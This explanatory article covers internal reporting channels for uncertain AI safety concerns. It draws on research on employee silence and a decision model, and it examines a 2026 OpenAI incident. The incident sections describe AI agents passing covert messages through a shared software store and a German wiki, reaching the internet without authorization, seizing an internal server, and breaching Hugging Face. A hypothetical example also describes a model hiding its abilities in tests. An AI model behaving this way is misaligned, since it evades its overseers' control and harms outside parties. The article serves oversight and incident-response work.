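# Reporting channels for uncertain safety concerns inside AI developers

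## Why people hold back concerns they cannot prove

A reporting channel lets people in an organization pass a concern to someone who can act on it. It may be a hotline, a web form, a compliance officer or a manager. Most formal channels began as ways to report misconduct such as fraud and harassment. They suit misconduct well because the person reporting it can usually name a rule and somebody who broke it.

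Staff who train, test and prepare large models for release at companies that develop advanced AI see things that nobody outside the company sees. Much of it is merely odd, such as a strange answer, a test that looks too easy, or a release date that leaves no time to look again. The person who notices usually can't show that anything is wrong. But if she keeps quiet, the people who decide on the release may never learn that there was a question, as happened at OpenAI between May and July 2026, when early signs did not reach the people in charge. Psychologists and management researchers have studied this kind of silence for more than fifty years, mostly in ordinary workplaces, and their results bear directly on how a reporting channel should work.

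### What makes a concern a gray-area concern

A gray-area concern is a worry about safety that its holder cannot prove and that may not break any rule. The facts are in doubt, and people with the same values and the same rulebook can interpret them differently. This distinguishes it from a rule violation, an incident, or a policy disagreement. A rule violation can be judged against a standard. If a company has promised to run a certain test before every release, staff can usually check the records to see whether a team skipped it. An incident has already happened, as when an AI agent has deleted a customer's files and staff want to know how. In a policy disagreement, the facts may be entirely clear. Two employees can know exactly what a contract with a defense ministry allows and still dispute whether the company should sign it.

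A concern can move from one of these categories to another as evidence comes in. The odd behavior may turn out to be real and cause harm, or somebody may discover that the team skipped a required check. But legal protections are often for people who report lawbreaking, so the employee with the earliest and least certain worry tends to be the least protected.

A hypothetical researcher at an AI developer is reading 2,000 transcripts of a model working through test tasks. In three of them, the model starts toward a correct answer, then drops it and gives a worse one. It seems to be hiding its ability. The launch is nine days away. Her manager has looked at the three transcripts and thinks they are noise.

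The manager may well be right. Three transcripts in 2,000 is 0.15%, and models produce strange text for many mundane reasons. But if he is wrong, the company's tests understate what the model can do, and the launch decision depends on those tests. There is no easy way to settle the question. If the manager rereads a random 200 of the 2,000 transcripts, there is about a 73% chance that he sees none of the three. If the researcher generates 2,000 new transcripts and the underlying rate is the same, she has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one more odd one, but she would learn only that the pattern recurs, not why. She has found no broken rule and no harm. She and her manager presumably agree that a model that hides its abilities should not ship on schedule, but they disagree about whether this model is hiding any.

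### What employees keep from their bosses

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees about concerns they had kept from their superiors. The interviewees worked in finance, consulting, pharmaceuticals, advertising and other industries, and all were taking part-time MBA classes at one large urban university. Thirty-four (85%) recalled at least one time they felt unable to raise something they thought important. Only about half said they were generally comfortable speaking up.

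The 85% figure is a poor guide to how common silence is in general. The researchers had told the classes what the study was about and offered a raffle for a restaurant voucher, so people with relevant experiences may have been more likely to volunteer. They also asked whether people had ever stayed quiet, so the figure includes anyone who did so just once in ten years. The interviews are more useful for their detail about what people withheld and why.

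Fifteen interviewees had kept quiet about the competence of a colleague or boss. Fourteen had kept quiet about problems in how the organization worked or performed, the category closest to a gray-area concern. One man at a non-profit said, "When there are holes in the research process, we generally don't say anything." Eight had withheld worries about ethics or fairness.

People could give several reasons for holding back. Twelve feared a label such as "troublemaker" or "complainer," 11 feared damage to relationships they relied on, and 10 thought that speaking up would change nothing. Nine feared retaliation, meaning harm done to someone at work because they reported, such as the loss of a job or a promotion. Thirteen also pointed to their own inexperience or low rank. The differences between these counts are too small to rank the fears with any confidence, but fear of retaliation did not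 dominate. This matters because it is much easier for a company to forbid managers to fire people for reporting than to stop colleagues from thinking of someone as difficult.

Milliken and colleagues also describe how being labeled a troublemaker could harm an employee, though they call this part speculative. Coworkers who hear the label start to read her ordinary questions as attacks. They leave her out of discussions and help her less, so her work suffers, which then seems to confirm the label. All of this can happen without any manager deciding to punish her, so an investigator looking for retaliation might find nothing.

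Later studies summarized by NYU Stern, where Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin all worked, also found that people who felt they had little power were more likely to withhold concerns. The effect, studied in a laboratory experiment, a survey of healthcare workers and a survey across many industries, was much weaker where people saw their supervisor as open to input. *Speaking up to higher-ups*, which draws on 89 interviews in two manufacturing units and two research and development units at a multinational technology company, concludes that leaders all the way up to senior management also affect whether employees think they can speak up. The researcher with the three transcripts may have an approachable manager and still hesitate because of how a vice-president once treated somebody else.

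Secondhand lessons like this were common in the 2003 interviews. One woman in financial services had heard how her boss answered a colleague's complaint and concluded, without trying the channel herself, that speaking up would achieve nothing and make her look bad.

### The belief that a concern needs data behind it

People also arrive at a company with rules about speaking up that nobody there taught them. In *Implicit Voice Theories*, Detert and Edmondson (2011) use the title phrase for beliefs, seldom examined, that it is dangerous or improper to raise certain things with one's superiors. In the first of four studies, they interviewed employees of a large corporation and found such beliefs behind a reluctance to offer even suggestions meant to help the company. They then used a survey to check whether the beliefs existed more widely, and developed questionnaires for five of them in two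 further studies. The beliefs helped to predict silence even after accounting for the usual explanations, such as personality and working conditions.

Knoll, Neves and colleagues, in *A multi-level approach to direct and indirect relationships between organizational voice climate*, list the five with sample questions:

- Whoever runs a process will take criticism of it personally.
- Nobody should speak up without solid data or a solution.
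- Nobody should raise a problem with the boss in front of the boss's own superiors.
- Nobody should surprise the boss in public; bad news goes to the boss in private first.
- Pointing out problems hurts one's career.

All five apply to the researcher nine days before launch. Somebody built the tests she doubts. Her manager has already given his view, so she would have to go over his head or contradict him in the launch meeting. She also has only three transcripts, which are not solid data. The questionnaire item for the belief about solid data is "Presenting underdeveloped, under-researched ideas to your group is never a good idea." If she followed it, she would wait for proof, which may never come for a gray-area concern.

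Knoll and colleagues argue that such beliefs work largely without deliberation. A person may know that she holds one and still not notice it influencing her. That would help explain why employees in earlier research described speaking up as futile or frightening even when they had channels available. It would also mean that a company can make reporting safer and see little change in behavior, at least for a while.

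A survey of 696 employees in 129 teams and 67 organizations tested part of this. With the manager's openness and the organization's general climate held constant, employees who scored one point higher on the beliefs reported about 0.6 of a point more silence out of fear and about 0.4 of a point more out of resignation. Roughly a fifth of the variation in the beliefs lay between organizations and slightly more between teams, so colleagues' beliefs were somewhat alike. Teams with more open managers held the beliefs less strongly. The survey did not follow people over time, so it leaves open whether closed managers teach these beliefs or whether people who hold them see their managers as closed.

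Other results are more mixed. Glassenberg (2012), in *Exploring Implicit Voice Theories at Work*, studied four organizations and found that the beliefs did not cluster by team, although they again predicted withholding beyond the effects of context and personality. In a separate experiment with written scenarios, the beliefs did not predict speaking up, which Glassenberg explained by saying that the scenarios had measured helping instead. *Managing Insidious Barriers to Upward Communication in Organizations* studied 1,032 employees of an investment firm and found that the belief about solid data mattered only in interaction with another trait. The evidence for the five beliefs as a group is therefore decent, but it is thinner for the belief about solid data, which matters most to gray-area concerns. The questionnaires also mostly cover suggestions and improvements, and someone who fears a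 catastrophe may behave differently from someone with an idea about workflow.

Training managers should help if managers shape employees' belief that a concern needs proof. But if people bring that belief with them from school and family, as Detert and Edmondson proposed, it is safer to design the part of the channel that receives concerns so that it plainly doesn't ask for proof.

### When colleagues have seen it too

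Of the 34 people in the 2003 interviews who had stayed silent, 26 thought that coworkers knew about the same problem and were also uncomfortable raising it. Two lines of research, which point to different causes, suggest that a widely known problem does not reach management sooner, even though more people could report it.

For *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke drifted into the room through a vent. Of the students who sat alone, 75% reported it. Only 10% did so when they sat with two people whom the experimenters had told to ignore the smoke. When three real participants sat together, someone reported the smoke in 38% of groups. If each of the three had acted as people did alone, at least one would have reported it in about 98% of groups. Participants who didn't report the smoke tended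 to explain afterward that they had taken it for something harmless, such as steam or vapor from the air conditioning.

The students saw calm faces and changed their minds about what the smoke was, rather than all recognizing a fire and leaving it to others. Similarly, an AI researcher whose four teammates scroll past the same odd transcripts may reasonably take their calm as evidence that nothing is wrong, without knowing that each of them is doing the same.

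*The voice bystander effect* (Hussain, Shu and colleagues, 2019) examines another reason people hold back, which is that they feel less obliged to act when others could act instead. The first study surveyed 132 employees and, by the Institute for Public Relations' account, 25 managers at a Fortune 500 company. The second was a laboratory experiment with 163 undergraduates, and the third was an online scenario experiment with 440 working adults. In all three, people who thought their peers already knew about an issue were less willing to raise it. The effect was stronger when those peers got on well with the manager, because they seemed better placed to speak.

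Maryland Smith's *The Science of Open Secrets at Work* (2019), an account from the business school of two of the authors, reports that the results held after the researchers controlled for whether participants felt safe and whether they thought speaking up would make a difference. So a company could make employees feel safe and convince them that speaking up matters, and still not hear about a problem that the whole team has noticed. These summaries do not give the size of the effect, which matters a great deal here.

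### A simple model of the decision to report

A simple calculation illustrates how these pressures combine. The model and its numbers were invented for this reference and have not been fitted to data.

Let *p* be the employee's own estimate of the chance that her concern is real. Any report has a downside of *c* for her, which covers her time, including preparation, and the awkward conversation. If the report is a false alarm, she loses a further *f*, mostly in reputation. If the concern is real, the report leads to action with probability *h*, and that action is worth *b* to her. Staying silent has a value of zero.

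If the concern is real, reporting brings her *h* × *b* on average, less *c*. If it isn't, she loses *c* + *f*. Weighting the two cases by their chances gives an expected value of

*p* × *h* × *b* − *c* − (1 − *p*) × *f*

and this is zero or more when

*p* ≥ (*c* + *f*) / (*h* × *b* + *f*).

The right-hand side is her reporting threshold, which is how likely she must think the concern is to be real before she reports it. In the table, *b* is always 100.

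| Situation | *c* | *f* | *h* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5 | 20 | 0.5 | 36% |
| Reporting takes less effort | 2 | 20 | 0.5 | 31% |
| False alarms cost less | 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 18% |
| Less effort and cheaper false alarms | 2 | 5 | 0.5 | 13% |
| True reports lead to action more often | 5 | 20 | 0.8 | 25% |
| All three changes | 2 | 5 | 0.8 | 8% |

Suppose the researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that her three transcripts show a real problem. She stays silent at the starting point, and she still stays silent if the company only gets better at acting on true reports, because that lowers her threshold for reporting only to 25%. She reports if the company makes reporting easy and keeps the consequences of a false alarm small.

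With these numbers, a simpler form does little by itself, and most of the drop comes from *f*, the penalty for being wrong. That makes sense for gray-area concerns in particular, because someone who thinks a concern is 20% likely to be real expects to be wrong four times in five, so the penalty matters a lot to them. Someone with a photograph of a forged signature can mostly ignore *f* because they are unlikely to be wrong.

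If the researcher believes she needs solid data and must first do the investigation herself, including the reruns and charts, the downside of reporting for her (*c*) might rise from 5 to 20 and her threshold for reporting from 36% to 57%. She then carries most of the reporter burden, which is the work and risk that a channel leaves with the person who reports: proving the concern, arguing for it, chasing an answer and being exposed.

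Futility has a stronger effect. If true reports lead to action only one time in 20, the threshold reaches 100%, and even an employee who is certain gains nothing on balance by reporting. The calculation also fits the bystander results. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that a colleague will report the same thing, her own report adds only half as much, and the threshold rises from 36% to 56%. If she thinks the chance is 90%, the threshold again reaches 100%. In the smoke-filled room, other people's calm instead lowers *p* and leaves the threshold unchanged.

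The model leaves out several factors. Milliken and colleagues note that weighing expected harms and benefits fits their interviews fairly well but misses the role of emotion. They add that frightened people more easily recall things that confirm their fear, and so overestimate the danger. If Knoll and colleagues are right, many people never weigh the options at all. The model also assumes that only false alarms carry an extra penalty, but a true report that embarrasses a powerful person may harm its author more than a mistaken one would. It allows only two choices, reporting or staying silent, although the researcher could also spend three of her nine days gathering evidence. The formula doesn't account for the disadvantage of waiting when there is a deadline.

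Two more omissions matter to the company as well as the employee. The value *b* is what action is worth to her, but the public may have far more at stake in a dangerous model, so the threshold that suits her can be much too high for everyone else. But a low threshold brings in many false alarms. Of the reports that people file right at an 8% threshold, 92% will point to no real problem. Somebody has to read them all, and if the readers become overwhelmed or cynical, *h* falls and the threshold rises again.

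### What is known about AI staff

Nearly all of this research comes from other industries. There is little direct evidence about people who build AI, and what exists is weak, though parts of their situation are clear.

Pay is one reason people hold back concerns. AI developers commonly give staff part of their compensation as equity, shares that they receive in portions over several years, so an employee who loses her job can lose much more than her salary. In the model, this raises both *c* and *f*. Equity also gives her and the colleagues whose work she would delay a stake in the company's success, and a delayed launch rarely helps the share price.

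A structural engineer with a doubt can describe it to a friend at another firm. Confidentiality terms generally prevent an AI researcher from showing internal transcripts to anyone outside the company, so her estimate of how likely her concern is to be right stays as vague as when she first read them. Some terms have gone beyond protecting secrets and barred people from criticizing the company. OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy only after revelations about its highly restrictive non-disparagement clauses, according to *AI Companies*, in which the non-profit AI Whistleblower Initiative (formerly OAISIS) calls on developers to publish their whistleblowing policies.

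Being on a small team can both encourage and discourage reporting. If only five people have read the transcripts, the bystander effect should be weaker, because the researcher has fewer colleagues to leave the reporting to. But an anonymous report gives little protection when its contents show that the sender is one of those five, and one of them has already argued about the concern with her manager.

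AIWI has also asked AI workers about their employers' reporting channels, through an anonymous survey and interviews with current and former insiders at leading developers. A large share of the interviewees did not know or understand their company's internal system. Some suspected that a report would achieve nothing, or that the channel was a trap. One respondent expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination," much as the MBA students had described two decades earlier. Another felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedures. According to at least one former insider, managers were automatically told when someone took internal whistleblowing training. If that is accurate, employees at that company could draw their managers' attention before reporting anything.

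AIWI does not report how many people it heard from or give any percentages. It also campaigns on the issue, and employees who agree to talk to a whistleblower group probably trust their companies less than their colleagues do. Its findings can show that some AI staff have these fears, but not how many.

In October 2026, *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reported a survey in which 82% of AI workers said they had stayed quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky. For 54%, this had happened more than once. Asked for their reasons, 42% named fear that the industry would blacklist them and 40% named fear of losing equity.

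The survey comes from Movchan Agency, a marketing agency. Its sample size and recruitment method are unknown, so we cannot tell whether the 82% describes staff at leading AI developers or only a few hundred self-selected respondents. The headline is also narrower than the question, which covered concerns about safety, capability or accuracy. The 82% could therefore include someone who said nothing about an inflated accuracy figure in a sales meeting. The reasons respondents gave are plausible, and the equity answer fits how the industry pays people, but the percentages are not reliable enough to support an argument about AI companies.

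Uncertain concerns are also harder to judge in AI than in older fields, where an employee can often compare what she sees with an accepted limit, such as a crack length or a radiation dose. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) wrote in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that the scientific foundations of modern AI were immature, that the field lacked a rigorous science of evaluation, and that experts disagreed about how likely severe harms were. No accepted number of odd transcripts in 2,000 obliges a company to postpone a launch. The researcher therefore can't tell in advance whether others will consider her report a good catch or a false alarm, and if the company launches on schedule and nothing visibly goes wrong, she may never find out which it was.

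## OpenAI, May to July 2026: early signs that did not reach the people in charge

In late May 2026, OpenAI staff saw some of the company's models doing things they were not supposed to do. Less than eight weeks later, the company learned that this had been an early sign of a break-in. During a July test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download. The models were running as agents, each using software tools to work through its task on its own. They were looking for the answers to their test, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

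Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), by analysts at the security research firm IANS, pointed to gaps in monitoring and governance. Almost everything public about what staff knew comes from OpenAI, mainly from a technical report and a blog post of August 26. The company had outside lawyers working on its response and good reason to choose its words carefully.

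### Late May: messages between agents

OpenAI was training agents that should have been working separately, but they began leaving each other notes in a shared internal store of software. In the first note, on May 12, an agent asked for a missing file. Around May 26, according to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team saw an agent using this improvised message board, as well as cases of internet access that the company had not allowed.

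Somebody could presumably check the internet access in the logs, so the facts were not really in doubt, but it was unclear what they meant. Agents that pass notes might be a curiosity, a fault in the setup, or the start of models working together against the limits set for them. The team probably had no quick way to find out which.

A report in May would have been more useful than the same report in July because training was still under way. OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that one of the models it began training in May and June later drove the break-in. Its researchers later reviewed one of the training runs behind that model and found that the more serious kinds of unauthorized communication had increased during the run. If someone had paused the training to ask about the notes, this behavior might not have grown.

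OpenAI has not said which team this was or whether its members told anyone. They may have told a manager who thought little of it, logged a bug, or assumed that the security staff already knew. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that the technical report contains essentially no reasoning from employees, and without that reasoning nobody outside the company can tell which of these happened. The case shows that what some people knew did not reach others, or meant too little to those it reached, but it does not prove that anyone kept silent.

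A short report with no theory would have been appropriate. It could have said that agents were leaving each other messages, that some were getting onto the internet, and that the reporter didn't know whether this mattered. It needed to reach both someone who could cut off the internet access and someone who understood how training goes wrong, because either of them alone might have treated half of it as someone else's responsibility. Employees may not have thought of using OpenAI's formal Raising Concerns Policy for something that looked like a strange log entry.

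### June 27: an alert with an explanation

On June 27, a security tool flagged a port sweep, in which a program tries many entry points on a network to see which are open. Responders traced it to agents taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. They also found that the agents were using the software store to exchange messages and to get into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

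OpenAI gave no reason for this advice in its technical report. Perhaps the port sweep no longer seemed alarming once it was traced to a model in a hacking test, because it then looked like part of the test rather than a possible intruder. The students in the smoke-filled room reasoned similarly when they decided that the smoke was steam. But knowing the source of the activity did not explain why supposedly isolated agents were communicating with each other.

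The on-call staff were closer to the decision than the May team and, on the available evidence, knew more. It is unclear whether they could have stopped the run themselves or only recommended stopping it. They seem to have asked whether they had to stop, which leaves anyone who wants to stop to supply the reason. Engineers worried about the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 faced a similar demand to prove danger.

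A written handover to misalignment researchers, who study the tendency of models to act against their developers' intentions, would have fitted here. It could have been graded "source found, behavior not understood", with an answer due before the run continued. Those researchers might also have heard about the May observation, and two independent sightings of the same message board, a month apart, would have been much harder to dismiss than one.

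### July 5 to 7: the restart

Late on July 4, the agents' activity overwhelmed the software store and it went down. The next day, responders found signs that someone had taken administrator-level control of it and opened a security incident. Over two days they took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flaws they had found and started a rebuilt version. Hacking tests resumed on July 7.

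By OpenAI's account, the leaders in charge of the response did not know on July 5 that the message board existed, or see the significance of the messages. Dane Stuckey, the company's chief information security officer, wrote on X in August that "we weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point." But people responding to a security alert had found the message board on June 27, eight days earlier. The same leaders were responsible for such alerts, so the case can't be explained only by researchers failing to tell the security team.

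The leaders seem to have dealt sensibly with the problem they could see, and they told the software's maker about the flaw. OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it had at first understood the later break-in "primarily as a security issue", and the response of July 5 and 6 fits the same pattern. Fixing a flaw can resolve a security issue, but it does little if the models themselves are searching for flaws. Agents were back on the internet in the first minutes of July 8, Greenwich time, and they had a new message board that afternoon. OpenAI kept the old board's storage, but the rebuild had wiped the board from the running system, so staff who looked there would no longer have come across the notes.

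OpenAI has not said who approved the restart. Whoever did was unusually well placed to delay it, because the tests had already stopped and keeping them off for another week required no confrontation. Before restarting, somebody could have asked every team working with these models whether it had seen anything strange. That would have worked better than waiting for a report, because people who hadn't thought an observation worth reporting in May might well have mentioned it when asked in July.

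### July 11 to 20: making the connection

The intrusion into Hugging Face ran from July 11 to July 13, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI noticed. The company had automated monitors that scanned models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but was not running them on these tests. It now estimates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in.

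Hugging Face announced on July 16 that intruders had broken in. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer asking about its own data, according to the technical report and Forlini (2026), *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. By then, one group at OpenAI had seen agents getting onto the internet, and another had cleaned up after agents that seized an internal server during a hacking test. An employee who connected these incidents with the public news of the break-in would have had only a hunch that OpenAI might have been responsible. A reporting channel that required evidence would have rejected that concern, though a search of OpenAI's own network logs might have settled it.

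The answer came instead from a new alert on July 19, when a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity involving internal credentials. The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside OpenAI. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI announced its involvement on July 21.

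### How much is hindsight

An investigator who works backward from the break-in will find the signs that pointed to it but miss those that looked just as strange and led nowhere. Judging the May team fairly requires knowing how many comparable oddities staff saw in May and June. OpenAI hasn't published a figure, and it may not have one, since people rarely write down an oddity they have dismissed. If 50 similar observations had reached the security leaders in those weeks, the one about the message board might have got no more attention than it did.

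The May sighting of an agent on the internet without permission probably looked ordinary, because models in training often cheat. OpenAI found that the vast majority of this cheating consists of finding answers on public websites or in old versions of code. Some shortcuts are welcome. In the training run that OpenAI examined, serious unauthorized messages became more common while the overall rate of unauthorized messages stayed roughly flat. A manager who only counted messages would have missed the increase. OpenAI saw it only in retrospect, with monitors it had tuned using what it learned from the incident.

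However, several similar oddities turned out to be real problems. Earlier in 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki and used it as a message board. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, described the events as closely parallel, and OpenAI confirmed them only after Reuters broke the story. By late September, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026), the company had notified dozens of outside parties about things its models had done online during training and testing, though it still considered Hugging Face the most severe case. These notifications make "probably noise" look like a worse guess than it must have seemed in May, although they don't show how many oddities were harmless.

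OpenAI's lack of hindsight is a much better excuse for its response in May than in July. On June 27, responders knew about the message board and knew that agents were using the store to get further into the network. By July 5, there was also an unauthorized administrator account. These were reasons to seek an explanation before the tests resumed, even without foreseeing the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In its blog post published the same day, it used "should" instead of "could".

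### OpenAI's escalation plan

OpenAI is adding a protocol for misaligned behavior to its AI Safety Incident Response Plan. The protocol will define which behaviors staff must escalate and how to respond at each level of severity. OpenAI's examples are attempts to get around boundaries, unauthorized coordination between agents or between runs, and getting past another company's security controls. The May team had apparently seen the first two. With such a list, its members would have had a rule to follow and would not have had to decide whether the notes mattered.

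Under the protocol, automated alerts and employees' observations will both go through triage, an initial sorting by urgency and by who should handle them. This could have brought the May sighting and the June alert to the same people. The protocol will also specify which teams must join a response and who decides whether to pause or end an activity, isolate a system, notify outsiders or approve a restart. That should make it less likely that a run continues because nobody is sure who should decide.

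The list of triggers will probably work best for a repeat of this incident. OpenAI wrote that agents' behavior can take new forms that fit no existing category, so the next worrying behavior may match none of the triggers, and whoever sees it will be in the same position as the May team. A lowest grade for "strange, and I can't say why" would help, but OpenAI's description of the plan does not include one.

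Much of this was still a plan in August, when OpenAI said it was also still reviewing the processes and habits that had shaped its response. No findings from that review appear to be public as of early December 2026, and outside investigators may publish findings first. In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) list inquiries by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general, and argue that the investigators should examine management's decisions as well as the models' behavior. A few internal messages from late May would be more useful for establishing who told whom than another reconstruction of the hacking.

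### What the 30-minute rule costs

As part of its response, OpenAI has already connected its monitors to a system that pages staff at any hour about the most severe alerts, such as a model crossing a critical security boundary. The safety, security and research teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes of the page that the alert is false. OpenAI separately aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags something concerning, so a run could continue for about an hour if both periods ran in full. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers the page.

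Under the rule, a run with a severe alert now stops unless someone can show that the alert is false. On June 27, the on-call staff seem to have worked under the opposite default, in which the run continued unless someone had a reason to stop it. They had confirmed that the activity was real, so the rule would have required them to pause the run, provided that the system had classed a port sweep as severe.

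The drawback is false alarms. OpenAI does not appear to have published how many severe alerts it gets or how many are false, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose the monitors check two million runs a week and wrongly raise a severe alert on one run in 100,000, which makes 20 false alarms a week. Suppose there is also one real problem a week, which the monitors catch. The number of needless pauses then depends on how many false alarms the teams can clear within half an hour.

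| False alarms cleared within 30 minutes | Needless pauses per week | Share of all pauses that were justified | How costly a missed problem must be for pausing to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1 | 50% | 2 times the cost of a pause |
| 80% | 4 | 20% | 5 times |
| 50% | 10 | 9% | 11 times |

Even the number of needless pauses in the bottom row seems acceptable for an activity that could lead to another incident like the one at Hugging Face. A pause may waste some hours of computing time and spoil an experiment. After the July incident, OpenAI paused a form of training on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold in late August. Any harm to Hugging Face would add to that. But few real problems would become that serious, so the average missed problem does much less harm, and ten needless pauses a week might not be worth it for milder alerts.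 This is a good reason to apply the rule only to severe alerts. The table also supports spending money on tools that help responders check alerts quickly, because raising the share cleared from 50% to 95% removes nine of the ten needless pauses without making the monitors less sensitive.

The effect on responders is harder to quantify. Someone who has been woken for 20 false alarms will expect the next to be false too, and after 25 minutes may start to accept weak evidence as "conclusive". But the rule also protects responders. In the model of the decision to report, the penalty for being wrong kept people quiet, and a responder who pauses a run because the rule requires it has less reason to fear that penalty than one who pauses it on her own judgment. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how managers treat the first few people whose pauses turn out to be unnecessary.

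It is also unclear whether an employee's report can trigger the 30-minute rule. OpenAI describes the rule in connection with its automated monitors, and it promises to triage "employee detection" but gives no deadline. Applying the rule to every employee's worry would be a mistake, because nobody could prove in half an hour that the hypothetical researcher's three odd transcripts were harmless, and any such report would halt work. But if her report has no deadline, it can go unread until after the launch. OpenAI is working toward tiered responses for its monitoring systems, and employees' reports need tiers too, with perhaps a day or a week for the milder ones.

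The part of the plan that relies on employees also needs people who are willing to report. In October 2026, a week after OpenAI fired Korbak, Wang and Balesni from safety and alignment jobs, the three wrote *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, addressed to the bodies that oversee safety at the company. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. They wrote that staff had been free to raise safety concerns and disagree openly until the firings, which left former colleagues afraid to speak and unsure what was acceptable. They are one side of a dispute, and their account of their former colleagues' mood is secondhand at best. But if they are right that staff could speak freely before, fear is a less likely explanation for what happened in May, and it is more likely that employees didn't know where to report an oddity. If they are also right about the effect of the firings,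 an employee who sees something similar now may be afraid to report it as well as unsure where to.

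## What OpenAI and Anthropic offer an employee who is unsure

On paper, staff at OpenAI and at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, have somewhere to take a concern. Both companies have published policies on raising concerns, which most of their competitors have not. The hypothetical researcher with three odd transcripts is a hard case for these policies because she can't point to a broken rule, she thinks there is only a 20% chance that anything is wrong, and the launch is nine days away.

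### Anthropic: a conversation is not a report

Anthropic's reporting policy grew out of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of commitments on handling catastrophic risks from its models. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate policy on how staff can report suspected breaches of those commitments, and a newer version dates from February 2026.

Under the February version, the researcher can start with an informal conversation, which Anthropic welcomes. This suits a gray-area concern well, since she can describe the transcripts to somebody outside her team and ask whether they sound familiar. But the company does not treat such a conversation as a report, and it does not start an investigation until someone files a report. She could easily believe she has reported the problem when the person she spoke to thinks it was only a conversation.

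An employee can report a concern by email or through an anonymous hotline. The policy requires her to act in good faith, but she doesn't have to be certain. This contradicts the common belief that nobody should speak up without solid data, and people who hold it probably need to hear otherwise from an official source.

Anthropic also asks reporters for detail but tells them to leave out sensitive technical information. The restriction is understandable if an outside company runs the hotline, as NAVEX did in the December version, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). But almost everything the researcher knows is sensitive technical information. She would probably have to write that three of 2,000 transcripts from a pre-launch test look wrong, say where they are stored, and hope that whoever reads the report can open them and knows what to look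 for.

In December, that reader was Jared Kaplan, who was then the Responsible Scaling Officer. Reports about the officer himself went to Anthropic's president. Someone in that job is more likely than a lawyer to see why the transcripts matter. But the officer is also responsible for carrying out the scaling policy, so he may take a report that the tests are weak as criticism of his own work, and the researcher may expect him to.

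Her bigger problem is that the policy covers only noncompliance, and nobody has broken a rule just because a model may be hiding its abilities. AIWI described the December version as explicitly incomplete, because Anthropic handled other kinds of misconduct under unpublished policies. The scope still looked narrow in July 2026, when Anthropic described the anonymous channel as specifically for potential violations of its commitments under the scaling policy. It listed two other channels for staff: an emergency alert system for incidents involving harmful uses of its services, and a general forum for sharing concerns and suggesting safety improvements.

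The forum is the natural place to raise the three transcripts. In its description, however, Anthropic gives no deadline for an answer there and promises anonymity only for the channel that deals with violations. If she wants anonymity, she has to report her observation as suspected noncompliance, for example by writing that the company is about to make a safety decision based on tests that don't meet its own standards. That accuses the people who built and approved the tests, which takes more nerve than saying "these look strange to me" and makes a false alarm more embarrassing.

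Under the February version, Anthropic's board gets quarterly updates. If the researcher files her report at a random point in the quarter, there is about a 10% chance that an update falls within the nine days before launch. The updates may help directors notice a pattern over a year, but they will rarely help with a particular release. In December, Anthropic had also promised to check how well the policy was working through monitoring and internal and external reviews. AIWI called this a first among leading AI companies, but noted that it had no details of what Anthropic would measure.

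### OpenAI: the track with deadlines and the track without

OpenAI's (2026) Raising Concerns Policy, issued on January 12, asks staff to speak up about "something that feels off". It defines an AI safety concern as any good-faith concern that OpenAI's products, models or services could pose a risk of harm to customers, other people or society. The researcher's worry clearly fits this definition, whose examples include gaps in testing and launch processes.

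OpenAI's definition of good faith also sets a low bar, lower than that of any law discussed below. She needs a reasonable belief that her safety concern "needs to be further addressed". She can believe that somebody should look into the matter while thinking that the transcripts are probably noise. A 20% chance of a real problem is plainly enough when a launch that depends on the tests is days away.

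The next steps depend on how the company classifies her report. OpenAI aims to acknowledge reports of misconduct, which covers breaches of law or company policy, within two business days. It checks for conflicts of interest and assigns an investigator, who collects documents, interviews people and tries to establish whether somebody broke a rule. The reporter gets an update within 30 days unless there are extenuating circumstances. For some complaints, such as harassment and retaliation, the company may contact the reporter 30 to 45 days after closing the case to ask whether anyone has retaliated.

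OpenAI promises much less for a safety concern. It says such concerns are "often best raised and discussed through normal business channels", so it would prefer that the researcher first keep talking to her colleagues. She can go at any time to the Compliance team or to the Integrity Line, which accepts anonymous reports and lets the company write back without learning who she is. The Compliance team reviews the concern with experts on the subject and may pass it to senior leaders, the company's Safety Advisory Group, or the board's Safety and Security Committee. The team tells her when the review has ended. OpenAI gives no timeline for any of these steps and states that the review is not a formal investigation.

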